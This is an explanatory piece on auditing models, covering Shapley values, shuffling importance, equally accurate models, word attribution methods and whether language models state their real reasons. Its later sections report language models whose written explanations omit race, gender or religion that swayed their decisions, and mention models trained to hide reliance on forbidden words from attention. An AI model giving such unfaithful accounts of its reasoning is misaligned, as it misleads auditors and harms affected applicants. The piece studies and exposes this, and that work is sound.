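Averaging absolute Shapley values keeps positive and negative values from cancelling out, but hides who gains and who loses. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) compared the Shapley values of three firms' hiring models on 172,242 applications. The models predicted whether an applicant would stay in the job for 90 days, and the values were grouped into seven areas of assessment. The firms' rankings of these areas by mean absolute value were weakly correlated, at 0.293 on average. The signed values, which show which applicants each area helped, had almost no correlation (−0.067). An auditor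 should therefore also average the signed values separately for each group of applicants.

### Impossible applicants

Shuffling a column breaks its link with the other columns. Shuffling years of work history, for example, can give an 18-year-old 30 years of it. The training data contains no one like this, so the model's output depends on how it extrapolates. Partial dependence has the same problem, because it might set everyone's age to 18, including people who have worked for decades. SHAP in its usual form has it too, because it combines one applicant's values with another's.

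Hooker, Mentch and Zhou showed that shuffling can distort importance scores when fields are correlated. In one experiment, the outcome depended on only one field, but a second field was closely correlated with it. No training case had one field high and the other low. In those empty regions, a decision tree uses the nearest training cases, which may be near in the irrelevant field. Shuffling moves many cases into the empty regions, so random forests gave the irrelevant field too much importance. Neural networks failed differently. The outputs of the 100 networks that the researchers trained varied much more away from the data. On real bicycle-hire data, temperature ranked high under ordinary shuffling but was quite unimportant when the researchers retrained the model after the shuffle.

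The errors can be very large. Borgonovo and colleagues predicted Boston house prices, in thousands of dollars, with a linear regression that included interactions between pairs of fields. Ordinary shuffling gave the zoning field an importance of about 220 and the crime rate about 95, though predicting the average price for every house gives a squared error of only about 84. When they restricted the shuffling to realistic combinations, both scores fell below 1, and two other fields, property tax and access to highways, ranked highest. SHAP also failed on this model. For a house with a predicted price of 6, it gave property tax a value of 448, partly because one of the invented houses had a predicted price of about −1,000.

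The random forest in the same study was much less affected, because a forest averages outcomes from its training data and so can't predict a price of minus a million dollars. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hooker and colleagues, since the wrong field can still get credit, and that error is harder to notice than an absurd price.

### Remedies and their costs

Shuffling work history only among people of similar age, which is called conditional shuffling, avoids most impossible applicants. But it requires either a model of how each field depends on the others or enough people who match on everything else, and close matches are rare when there are dozens of fields. Borgonovo and colleagues' method predicts each field from the others on a transformed scale and shuffles only the part it can't predict. They proved that this gives realistic data if the dependence between fields follows a form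 called a Gaussian copula. Their other conditional method, which generates synthetic "knockoff" copies of the fields, still gave zoning an importance of 54.

Retraining the model without the field, or after shuffling it, also avoids the problem but requires a new model for every field. Hooker and colleagues found that conditional shuffling and the retraining methods ranked fields in much the same order. A weakness of all these methods is that they reduce the measured importance of correlated fields.

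How serious this is depends on what importance should mean. Hooker and colleagues prefer these methods to ordinary shuffling. Zhu and Apley consider underestimating an important field just as bad as extrapolating, and propose an importance score based on accumulated local effects. In a linear model, this score gives a field the same importance whatever its correlations. That seems better for an auditor of the lender's formula, in which postcode adds 10 points whether or not income predicts postcode. Someone deciding which data to collect would care more about the information that only postcode provides.

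*TRIP* (2025) proposes a statistical test that flags fields where extrapolation may have inflated the permutation score. In the paper's simulations, the test separated correlated fields from independent ones, so an auditor could run it first and use the methods that need more computation only on the fields it flags.

### Equally accurate models can rely on different fields

If the stable income and permanent job columns nearly always match, a model can give all 30 points to either one or split them, with hardly any difference in accuracy. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed reporting a field's lowest and highest importance among all models of a given type that are nearly as accurate as a chosen benchmark.

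They applied this to COMPAS, the commercial risk score that ProPublica's reporters had examined. They couldn't run COMPAS itself, so they built models that predicted its scores from Florida court records on 3,373 defendants. They counted a model as good if its error was no more than about 10% above the benchmark's.

| Fields shuffled together | Benchmark model | Lowest among good models | Highest among good models |
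|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 | 1.56 |
| Age, prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 | 3.61 |

Shuffling race and sex raises the benchmark's error by 9%, but the range allows for good models that ignore both fields and for others whose error would rise by as much as 56%. Fisher and colleagues concluded that race and sex were probably not the main factors in COMPAS. Their conclusion assumes that at least one of their good models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on unmeasured proxies, which is hard to check without access to COMPAS.

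The problem varies a lot between datasets. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared the field ranking from the single best tree with the ranking from at least 10,000 nearly optimal ones. The correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means they are identical, was 0.71 on a diabetes dataset, 0.02 on a steel annealing dataset and −0.22 on a banking dataset. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised the banking correlation to 0.64, so even a modest collection of models can help.

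In credit models, the ranking of the most important fields seems fairly stable. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) trained 100 models of credit card default, and the customer's credit limit had the highest total absolute SHAP value in 96 of them and the second highest in the other four. Fields in the middle of the ranking changed position much more. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) also found high agreement between the SHAP rankings of different credit models. But auditors are often interested in a field like postcode, which may well fall in the middle, where rankings are less stable.

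Averaging importance scores across many models can mislead. If half of the good models use stable income and half use permanent job, the average describes none of them. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) therefore recommends checking whether the explanations cluster around a single one before summarising them. Counting how often good models include each field can also help. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) notes that a field that appears in only some of them may have correlated substitutes.

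An auditor with access to only one model can still use its importance scores as evidence about the decisions that model made. The scores may not apply to the lender's next model, even if it is just as accurate and trained on similar data, so the auditor should repeat the measurement after each retraining. Heavy reliance on postcode also doesn't prove that the lender needed postcode to predict repayment. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) cites research showing that a model picked at random from a set of good models may be much more discriminatory than the least discriminatory model in the set. To find out whether the lender had a better option, the auditor needs the training data or the other models that the lender considered.

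## How are the words in a text scored?

The simplest text classifiers need no separate attribution method because every word has a weight that anyone with access to the model can read. In a neural network, a word's effect depends on the words around it, so an attribution method has to estimate that effect.

### Reading the weights

A bag-of-words model records how often each word occurs and ignores word order. If the model is linear, a word's contribution to the score is its weight multiplied by its value in the document. With plain counts, a word with a weight of −4 that appears twice in a CV lowers the score by 8. Sorting the words by weight gives a keyword list for the whole model.

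Many of these models use TF-IDF values instead of plain counts, which makes rare words count for more. In the version that Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) analysed in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, the software multiplies each count by

log[(N + 1) / (N_w + 1)] + 1

where N is the number of documents in the collection and N_w is the number that contain the word. It then rescales the values so that long documents don't get larger ones overall. In a collection of 10,000 CVs, a word that appears in all of them has a factor of 1, and a word that appears in 99 of them has a factor of 5.6. An auditor who reads only the weights could therefore underestimate a rare word such as "women's".

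A linear bag-of-words model must give "women's" the same weight in "women's chess club" and "women's health clinic". A neural classifier can treat the word differently in each phrase because it repeatedly mixes the words' embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them. This makes it more accurate, but it also means that no single weight belongs to "women's".

### Deleting one word at a time

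Occlusion applies the one-at-a-time procedure to text, removing each word in turn and rerunning the model:

score of word i = f(text) − f(text without word i)

To score a word, the software can leave it out, replace it with a placeholder, or set its embedding to zeros, then measure how much the model's output changes. A text of n words takes n + 1 runs, one on the full text and one for each word. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) is an early example of this method applied to neural text models. It also describes a search for words whose removal improved a decision, since these may show that the model relies on something it should ignore.

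Occlusion is easy to explain to a client or a court, but like the procedure for tables, it can miss an effect that either of two inputs is enough to cause. Suppose that a hiring model scores a CV as

score = 70 − 20 × min(1, a + b)

where a is the strength of the gender signal from "she" and b is the strength of the signal from "women's". Each is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is not. Either word is enough to cost the applicant 20 points, and having both costs no more. A CV with both words scores 50. If we delete "she", "women's" remains and the score is still 50. The same happens if we delete "women's" and keep "she". Occlusion therefore gives both words zero, even though the model penalizes the applicant for being a woman.

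Shapley values handle this case better. If we start from a CV with neither word, whichever one we add first lowers the score by 20, and adding the other changes nothing. Each word comes first in half of the orders, so each gets −10. Deleting both words together would also reveal the penalty, but the auditor would have to know in advance which words to delete together.

### LIME for text

The text version of LIME makes its altered copies, 5,000 by default, by deleting words. For each copy, it randomly picks how many of the document's distinct words to delete, chooses that many at random, and removes every occurrence of them. A copy missing half of the distinct words gets about half the weight of the original text, and one missing nine-tenths gets about 2%. The linear model uses the presence or absence of each word as its features.

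Mardaoui and Garreau worked out what these scores converge to when LIME makes enough copies. For a linear TF-IDF model, a word's score is about 1.36 times the product of its weight and its TF-IDF value, and words that the model ignores score almost zero. The factor is above 1 because deleting other words raises the rescaled values of the remaining ones. They also studied a rule that returns 1 if a review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". For a long review with all three words, and with all copies weighted equally, their formulas give about 0.7 for "food" and 0.2 for each of the others, which seems a fair description of the rule.

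In the hiring model, the same formulas give "she" and "women's" −10 each if all copies of a long CV count equally. At LIME's default settings, each gets only about −7, because copies with few deletions count for more, and most of those still contain the other word. The width of the weighting can also change a score's sign. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, "came" had a negative score at a width of 0.1 and a positive score at the default of 0.25. They knew of no principled way to choose the width.

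### The newsgroup classifier

The best-known success of LIME for text comes from the 2016 paper that introduced it. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject and mostly come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. Removing the headers didn't solve the problem, because the classifier then used the names of people who posted often.

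The researchers also collected 819 web pages on each of the two subjects. The classifier labelled only 57.3% of these pages correctly, when guessing would give 50%. They trained a second version after removing many of the misleading words by hand, and it did worse on the held-back posts, at 88.6%, but better on the web pages, at 69.0%. A developer who looked only at accuracy on the held-back posts would have chosen the wrong classifier. People recruited online, with no training in machine learning, were good at choosing the better one after seeing a few explanations from each. Others improved the first classifier by marking words to remove, which took each person under four minutes per round.

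These people succeeded partly because "Host" obviously has nothing to do with religion. In a hiring model, a hobby more common among men would be much harder to recognise as a problem, because a reader could easily think of an innocent reason for it to matter.

### Gradient times input

The gradient is the rate at which the model's output changes when we change an input very slightly. A neural network's software can compute it for every number in every embedding with one forward and one backward pass, however long the text is. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, point out that the gradient by itself measures only how sensitive the model is to a word. To estimate how much the word contributed, we multiply each number in its embedding by the matching gradient and add up the products:

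score of word i = xᵢ · ∇ᵢf(x)

where xᵢ is the embedding of word i and ∇ᵢf(x) is the list of gradients for that embedding. In a linear model, this is just the weight multiplied by the value.

A gradient measures only the effect of very small changes to the input, and these may not affect the output. In the hiring model, a + b is 2 for a CV with both words, well past the point at which the penalty stops growing. Changing either signal slightly makes no difference, so both gradients, and therefore both scores, are zero. Gradient times input therefore fails on the same CV as occlusion, for much the same reason.

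### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradients along a straight path from a reference to the actual text. The score of word i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∇ᵢf( x′ + α(x − x′) ) dα

where x′ is the reference, usually a text whose embeddings are all zeros. At α = 0 we have the reference, at α = 0.5 every word's embedding is at half strength, and at α = 1 we have the actual text.

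The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the text and the reference. Each small step along the path from the reference to the text changes the output by a sum of terms, one for each word. A word's term is the change in its embedding multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to that embedding. Adding up the terms for all words and steps gives the total change in output. Integrated gradients adds up the same terms separately for each word to get that word's score, so the scores have the same total.

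In the hiring model, the path raises both signals from 0 to 1 together. The score falls until a + b reaches 1, halfway along the path, and is flat after that. Each word's gradient is −20 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is −10. Multiplying by the change in the signal, which is 1, gives −10 for each word.

The software approximates the integral in a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation network needed up to 1,000. They recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is off. On a classifier that predicts the type of answer to a question, their method confirmed that the classifier treated "how many" as a sign of a numeric answer. It also showed that the classifier treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, the kind of accidental association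 an auditor would want to find.

Many other paths from the reference to the text would also give scores with the right total. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight one is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with identical roles and values. Shapley values also give such inputs equal scores, but they average over all the paths that switch on one word at a time, so the two methods can disagree. Suppose "women's" sends a signal of 3 instead of 1. The penalty then reaches its limit a quarter of the way along the straight path, and integrated gradients gives −5 to "she" and −15 to "women's", while the Shapley values are still −10 each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective". For a discrimination audit, the equal split seems more useful because either word alone lowers the applicant's score by the full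 20 points.

| Method | "she" | "women's" | Work for a CV with 300 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | 301 runs |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | one forward and backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | −10 | −10 | usually 20 to 300 such passes |
| LIME, default width | about −7 | about −7 | 5,000 runs |
| Shapley values | −10 | −10 | about 300 runs for each sampled order |

The gradient methods need far less computation than LIME, but they require access to the model's internals. An outside auditor who can only submit texts and read scores has to use occlusion, LIME or sampled Shapley values, or, if the classifier is a language model, prompt it to explain its output.

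### From embeddings and word pieces to words

A gradient method first scores every number in a word piece's embedding, which may contain hundreds of them. Adding up these scores gives the piece a signed score and preserves the total. Some software instead takes a norm, such as the square root of the sum of squares, which can't be negative. If a piece has two embedding scores, +3 and −3, their sum and mean are both zero, but the norm is about 4.2. The norm shows that the piece has some influence but hides whether it helped or harmed the applicant. The mean gives a direction, but that direction can easily be wrong. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason mean-based scores did much worse than norms at revealing biased hate speech predictions.

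The scores for the pieces of a word then have to be combined into one score for the word. Suppose the model splits a surname into three pieces with scores of −6, +2 and −5. The sum is −9, the mean is −3, and the largest in size is −6. The sum is the natural choice for integrated gradients and Shapley values because it preserves the total for the text. The mean makes words with many pieces look less important, which matters in audits because models often keep common names whole and split rarer ones. Averaging could therefore make a penalty for an unusual surname look smaller than an equal penalty for a common one.

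LIME avoids the problem by deleting whole words. An auditor can do the same with occlusion or Shapley values by treating all the pieces of a word as a single feature. The word's Shapley value can then differ from the sum of the pieces' separate values, because the pieces interact. It is less clear how LIME's word deletions interact with a model that reads word pieces. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) leaves that question for future work.

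### Attention weights and the dispute over them

Many text classifiers already compute an attention weight for each word. The attention mechanism uses these weights, which are positive and add up to 1, to take a weighted average of the words' representations. A user can display the weights as a heat map without extra computation, and may interpret the highest ones as showing which words the model "looked at". But a modern language model has many layers, each with several sets of weights (called heads), so the user has to decide how to combine them.

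In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights show which words were responsible for a prediction. They mostly used recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text word by word. The average rank correlation between attention and gradient scores, which would be 1 if the rankings were identical, was only 0.37 on movie reviews and about 0.1 on posts about hockey and baseball. They also changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. In one negative review, the model gave "waste" the highest weight, but moving the attention to "was" barely changed the prediction, so the two sets of weights can't both be right about which word was responsible.

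Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply, *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), accepted the correlation results but not the experiment with altered weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each review, without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete models that made the same predictions with different attention weights, although the weights differed less than in the earlier experiment. They then used both sets of weights in a much simpler model that considered each word separately. On movie reviews, this model scored 0.905 out of 1 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all words, and 0.700 with the alternative weights. The original weights evidently contained some information about which words matter.

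Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that on two news datasets, a model with equal weights on every word did almost as well as one with learned attention, so attention can explain little in such cases. They concluded that whether attention is an explanation depends on if people want a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results are a reason for caution for anyone seeking a single faithful explanation. Serrano and Smith (2019) similarly concluded in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that attention predicts a word's importance, but very noisily.

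Later work has mostly strengthened the case against using attention to find the words responsible for a decision. Bastings and Filippova argue that methods designed for this purpose, such as integrated gradients, cover the whole computation from input to output. Attention weights describe only one point in the middle, where a word's representation may already contain information from other words. They also cite Pruthi and colleagues, who trained models to put little attention on forbidden words while still relying on them. A developer could use this technique to hide discrimination from an auditor.

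Lopardo and colleagues derived formulas for gradients and LIME scores in a network with one attention layer. Both formulas include what the network does after the attention step. If the last layer multiplies a word's contribution by zero, the word's LIME score is close to zero however much attention it gets. Attention weights are also never negative, so they can't separate words that raised a score from words that lowered it. In a film review they analysed, attention ranked "popular" first, unlike all the other methods. Their proofs don't cover deeper networks, but there seems to be no reason to expect attention to become a better guide when more layers process its results.

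*User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) says that attention's ability to explain predictions "remains debated". *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) uses attention to highlight sentences in legal cases, then checks the highlights by removing the highest-scoring sentences to see whether the prediction changes. An auditor can likewise use attention to find words worth testing, but shouldn't treat a low weight as evidence that a word had no effect on the prediction.

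### Testing whether the scores are faithful

The usual test of faithfulness is to delete the words with the highest scores and measure how far the prediction falls. DeYoung and colleagues' *ERASER* (2019), a collection of datasets for testing explanations, calls this measure comprehensiveness and pairs it with sufficiency, the fall when only the highest-scoring words remain. A good explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Sarpong and Commey note that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent.

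The result depends on how many words the tester deletes. In the hiring model, the Shapley values correctly give "she" and "women's" equal shares, but deleting only the top word changes nothing, so the explanation seems to fail. Deleting both words raises the score from 50 to 70, and the explanation passes. Many tests therefore use a range of cut-offs. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) deletes 5% of the text at a time and records whether the predicted class changes. It also warns that such tests can favour methods that zero out words themselves, at least when the tester measures changes in probability. These methods are partly being tested with the same operation they use to produce their explanations.

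A more serious problem, as with shuffled columns in a table, is that the altered texts may be unlike anything in the model's training data. If a CV's 20 most important words are removed, its score may change because the model has lost relevant information, or because the model behaves unpredictably on broken text. Sundararajan and colleagues found that every empirical test they could think of mixed up errors in the attribution method with errors in the model and effects of altering the data, so they justified integrated gradients with axioms instead. Axioms can rule out some defects, but they don't show that an explanation is useful.

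One way to reduce the problem is to change as little of the text as possible. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) uses sentences that contain exactly one word from a list of positive and negative words, and deletes only that word. If a sentence contained a second sentiment word, it would still convey sentiment after the deletion, just as "women's" still indicates gender after "she" is deleted. Since the researchers know which way the output should move, they can also check whether their test can detect a faithful explanation at all.

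Another way to test a scoring method is to use it on a model whose important words are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, and LIME found over 90% of those words. Deleting words one at a time did much worse on decision trees, where a single deletion often doesn't change the prediction. These results are reassuring about LIME, though it is least needed for simple classifiers.

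An explanation can do well on a deletion test and still be incomplete. *DMDIntel* (2026) found that on hate speech data, masking the words chosen by integrated gradients often greatly reduced accuracy, because the method picked out a few explicit terms. But the method tended to miss words whose importance depended on context.

Some tests compare the scores with words that people have highlighted. *ERASER*, for example, includes human annotations of the passages that support each answer. Agreement with these annotations shows that an explanation is plausible to people, but not that it is faithful to the model. If a hiring model penalizes the word "women's", a faithful explanation should show this, even though no recruiter would have highlighted the word as a reason to reject someone.

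### Keyword lists for a whole model

To see which words matter across many texts, auditors can average each word's scores over all its occurrences. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of dementia detection, calculates both a signed and an absolute mean for each word. Both means have the same weaknesses for words as for the fields of a table.

Suppose "women's" occurs in four CVs. It scores −12 in "women's chess club", −8 in "women's college", and +10 in each of two mentions of a "women's health clinic". The signed mean is zero, so the word would not appear on a list of harmful words. The absolute mean is 10, which would put it near the top of a list of influential words without showing that it lowered two applicants' scores. A reader needs the separate scores and the phrases they come from to see where the word helped applicants and where it hurt them.

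If a word's scores are averaged, one unusual CV can put it at the top of the list. Ribeiro and colleagues instead add up the absolute scores and take the square root, which favours words that influence many texts. This is better for finding a model's main patterns, but it can push rare surnames or the names of small religious organisations far down the list. An auditor looking for discrimination should therefore report how often each word occurs and examine the rare words separately.

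A keyword list also has the faults of the scores used to build it. If "she" and "women's" usually appear together, a list based on occlusion may contain neither. The list can't show negation, phrases, or a rule that applies only when two words occur in the same CV. Bastings and Filippova say that a set of separate word scores is an explanation "only in a very narrow sense".

Ribeiro and colleagues addressed this by showing people a few complete texts with their explanations, chosen to cover together as many of the important words as possible. People who saw these texts were much better at picking the more reliable newsgroup classifier than people who saw a random selection. An auditor can similarly keep several example sentences for each keyword, including some in which the keyword raised the score and some in which it lowered the score.

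## Can a language model simply be asked for its reasons?

A language model can classify applicants without any training on past cases. The user writes an applicant's details into a prompt, one field per line, or pastes in a whole CV, and requests a decision or a probability. The user can then ask which fields or words mattered, which takes far less computation than estimating Shapley values. But the model generates this explanation as it generates any other text, and nothing ensures that it matches the computation behind the decision.

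A user can ask the model for its reason for one decision, such as "refused because of high debt", either along with the decision or afterwards. A user can also ask how a field affects decisions in general, such as whether higher income makes approval more likely, without giving the model any applicant's data. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. This reasoning is better evidence in principle, because the answer depends partly on the text the model has already written. But the answer can also depend directly on parts of the prompt that the reasoning leaves out.

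Suppose that a language model decides exactly as the loan formula does and explains its refusal of applicant (1,0,0) by his high debt. The rationale is true, but a reader would expect the model to refuse applicant (1,0,1) too, since she has the same debt. The model approves her because she lives in the north. A true rationale can therefore hide the postcode rule, so an auditor has to check what it omits as well as what it includes.

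### Stated effects and SHAP values

In October 2025, AlMarri and colleagues compared language models' statements about loan data with the models' Shapley values. They used about 396,000 loans from LendingClub, a US peer-to-peer lender. They removed borrowers' addresses and other fields, partly to stop the language models from using outside knowledge about places. The three models, versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen, had 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and were given no example loans. Boosted trees trained with LightGBM ranked a repaid loan above a defaulted one 73% of the time, compared with 61% to 67% for the language models.

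In one prompt, the language models were asked for both a probability of repayment and a brief explanation. In another, they were given only the name of a field and asked whether it would affect the application positively, negatively or not at all. According to the Shapley values, the language models relied on many of the same fields as LightGBM but weighted them differently. The loan's risk grade, for example, had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.079 in Gemma and 0.013 in LightGBM.

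The published comparison between the models' statements and their Shapley values covers only two fields. The statements and values broadly agreed on sub-grade, a finer version of the risk grade. For the ratio of debt to income, all three models answered that a higher ratio makes repayment less likely, but Gemma's Shapley values suggested that high ratios raised its estimates of the likelihood of repayment.

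The follow-up in December covered many more fields. AlMarri and colleagues asked four open models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict which of 7,027 Polish companies would go bankrupt within a year, which of 79,206 loans would be repaid, and which of 23,001 finance workers in Hong Kong would not have their licences renewed. They also asked each model whether each numerical field had a positive, neutral or negative impact, once with a request for a brief rationale and once without.

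To find the direction of a field's actual effect, they calculated the correlation between its values and its Shapley values. They counted a correlation above 0.1 as positive, one below −0.1 as negative, and anything in between as neutral. The table gives the share of fields for which a model's statement matched this direction, averaged over the three datasets.

| Model | No rationale requested | Rationale requested |
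|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) | 50.0% | 57.2% |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | 45.6% | 47.2% |
| Mistral v0.3 (7 billion) | 28.9% | 37.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 25.0% | 29.4% |

Picking one of the three answers at random would give 33%, so two of the models did worse than chance without a rationale. Many of the mismatches involved a model's three most important fields.

Requesting a rationale raised the number of matches from 69 to 78 over all 188 answers, which could easily be chance. AlMarri and colleagues describe the improvement as moderate but consistent. All four averages rose, but the number of matching fields fell in four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset. For example, Mistral's matches fell from 7 to 4 of the 20 bankruptcy fields and rose from 3 to 7 of the 12 loan fields.

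### Did the models answer from the field names?

AlMarri and colleagues suggest that the models' statements reflected the everyday meaning of words in the field names, such as "cash", "profit" and "liabilities", rather than how the models used the data. On the bankruptcy data, both Qwen and Mistral stated that their most influential field had a positive impact, although its Shapley values fell as the field's value rose. The researchers propose replacing the field names with neutral labels, which would also show how much the answers depend on the names.

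The wording of the prompt may partly explain the poor results. The question was about a field's impact on "the classification task", not on the model's own predictions, so a model could describe the world correctly and still get the answer wrong. The word "positive" is also ambiguous. In the bankruptcy task it was supposed to mean that the field made bankruptcy more likely, but a model might call profit positive because profit is good for a company. These results are a good reason not to use such answers as explanations of a decision, but a clearer question might have produced better answers.

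Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, designed a test in which the everyday meanings of attributes did not help models answer. They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, each with random preferences about five attributes. For example, one character might be buying a flat and strongly prefer low ceilings. The training examples included the characters' choices but not the weights behind them. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute, and compared the answers with weights estimated from the models' actual choices.

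The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Versions without the preference training scored 0.10 and −0.01, so guessing from the attribute names can't explain the result. The researchers then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to about 0.75. Reports about preferences that the researchers hadn't trained into the models also improved, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o. Language models can therefore report some of what drives their choices, but the test didn't cover attributes that a model has learned not to use or mention, such as race in a hiring decision.

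### SHAP as the yardstick

The comparison with SHAP also depends on how good the Shapley values are, since they are estimates. AlMarri and colleagues acknowledge that different background rows or more sampling could change them. The bankruptcy fields are mostly financial ratios with shared components, such as total assets, so replacing one ratio at a time can produce a combination that no company could have.

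Reducing a field's effect to one direction creates further errors. If a model gives low scores to both very young and very old companies, the correlation can be close to zero, and "neutral" then counts as the right answer for a field that matters a lot. Correlation also ignores the size of an effect. In the October study, loan length had a mean absolute SHAP value in Qwen that rounded to 0.000. "Neutral" would fairly describe such a field, but the December scoring would count it as wrong if the tiny values rose or fell steadily.

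*TabSHAP* (2026) warns that when a table row is written as a prompt, deleting word pieces can break the prompt and change the output for reasons unrelated to the field. Its method therefore removes whole fields, such as "Age: 50". AlMarri and colleagues avoided this problem by changing whole values.

Researchers can test a model's stated reasons without SHAP by using data generated from a known rule. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) used 20 small datasets with two fields each, and asked a language model for its predictions and the rule it had used. The predictions and the stated rule both matched the data in six cases, and neither did in ten. In the other four, the predictions were right but the stated rule was wrong, which is the clearest evidence of unfaithful explanations. In the ten failures, the model may have correctly described a bad rule that it was using.

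### Explanations that leave out social group

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, tested models' explanations by changing the facts in a question. In one example, they asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. The man was intelligent and compassionate, and the woman liked helping people and was good at solving problems. Over 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it chose the 54-year-old woman 70% of the time. The explanations cited the candidates' traits, skills and ages, but never their gender. One said that the older woman's age might be an advantage, although the model had usually chosen the younger candidate when the 54-year-old was a man.

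To measure this more generally, they used a second language model to list the concepts in each question, such as age or wealth, and to rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. The effect of a concept is the average, over the rewritten questions x′, of

Σ p(y | x′) log[ p(y | x′) / p(y | x) ]

where x is the original question, p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to it, and the sum runs over the possible answers. The effect is zero if rewriting the question leaves the probabilities unchanged. The researchers also measured how often the explanations cited each concept as an influence. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between the concepts' effects and these citation rates, so explanations score well if they mostly cite the concepts that matter most.

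They applied the method to 30 ambiguous questions from a benchmark on social stereotypes and collected 50 responses to each version. GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but with so few questions the margins of error overlap heavily. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o's explanations all cited the men's tasks, which had an effect of only 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64.

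Some of these omissions concealed caution rather than prejudice. GPT-4o almost always answered that the question couldn't be decided, and gave its ambiguity as the reason. When the researchers removed the mention of the men's wealth, the question was no clearer, but the model often chose the man who was asking for help, so the mention of wealth had evidently contributed to its refusal to choose. GPT-3.5's explanations hid social bias more often, even though its overall score was the highest, so an auditor needs to know which concepts the explanations omit as well as the score. The questions come from a set designed to elicit rationalisations of biased answers, and omissions may be less common elsewhere. Telling the models to avoid stereotypes did not make their explanations more faithful.

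### Written reasoning in hiring and lending

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran swap tests on real CVs from the information technology sector, using names to signal race and gender. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate, which worked when the prompts were simple. When the researchers added details from the employer's careers page, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points between groups. The differences consistently favoured Black over white candidates and women over men.

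The researchers then examined the reasoning that three commercial models wrote before deciding, in the settings where their decisions were biased. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender. The researchers looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which had been trained to reason before answering, in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 points more often. Its decision changed with the demographic signal on 63 CVs, and its reasoning didn't acknowledge race or gender for any of them. A few of these changes may have been random, but random changes would not produce a gap that large in one direction.

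Writing out the reasoning did affect some decisions. With details about Meta in the prompt, three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no, and no measurable gap when they reasoned first. The gap returned when the researchers added the instruction about the top 10%. An auditor should therefore test a model with the same prompt and answer format that the employer uses.

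Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of test and extended it to loans and university admissions. A language model suggests attributes that might affect decisions and writes two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without. The researchers counted an attribute as an unstated bias if it had a statistically significant effect on decisions and the tested model's reasoning cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. They used "bias" to mean any systematic shift, fair or unfair.

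All seven models tested had such biases, mostly of 2 to 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans to members of minority religions 3.7 points more often, but its explanations mentioned religion in only 12.4% of cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other. Two Gemma models approved loan applications written in a formal tone 3 to 4 points more often, a bias that an auditor who tested only race and sex would have missed.

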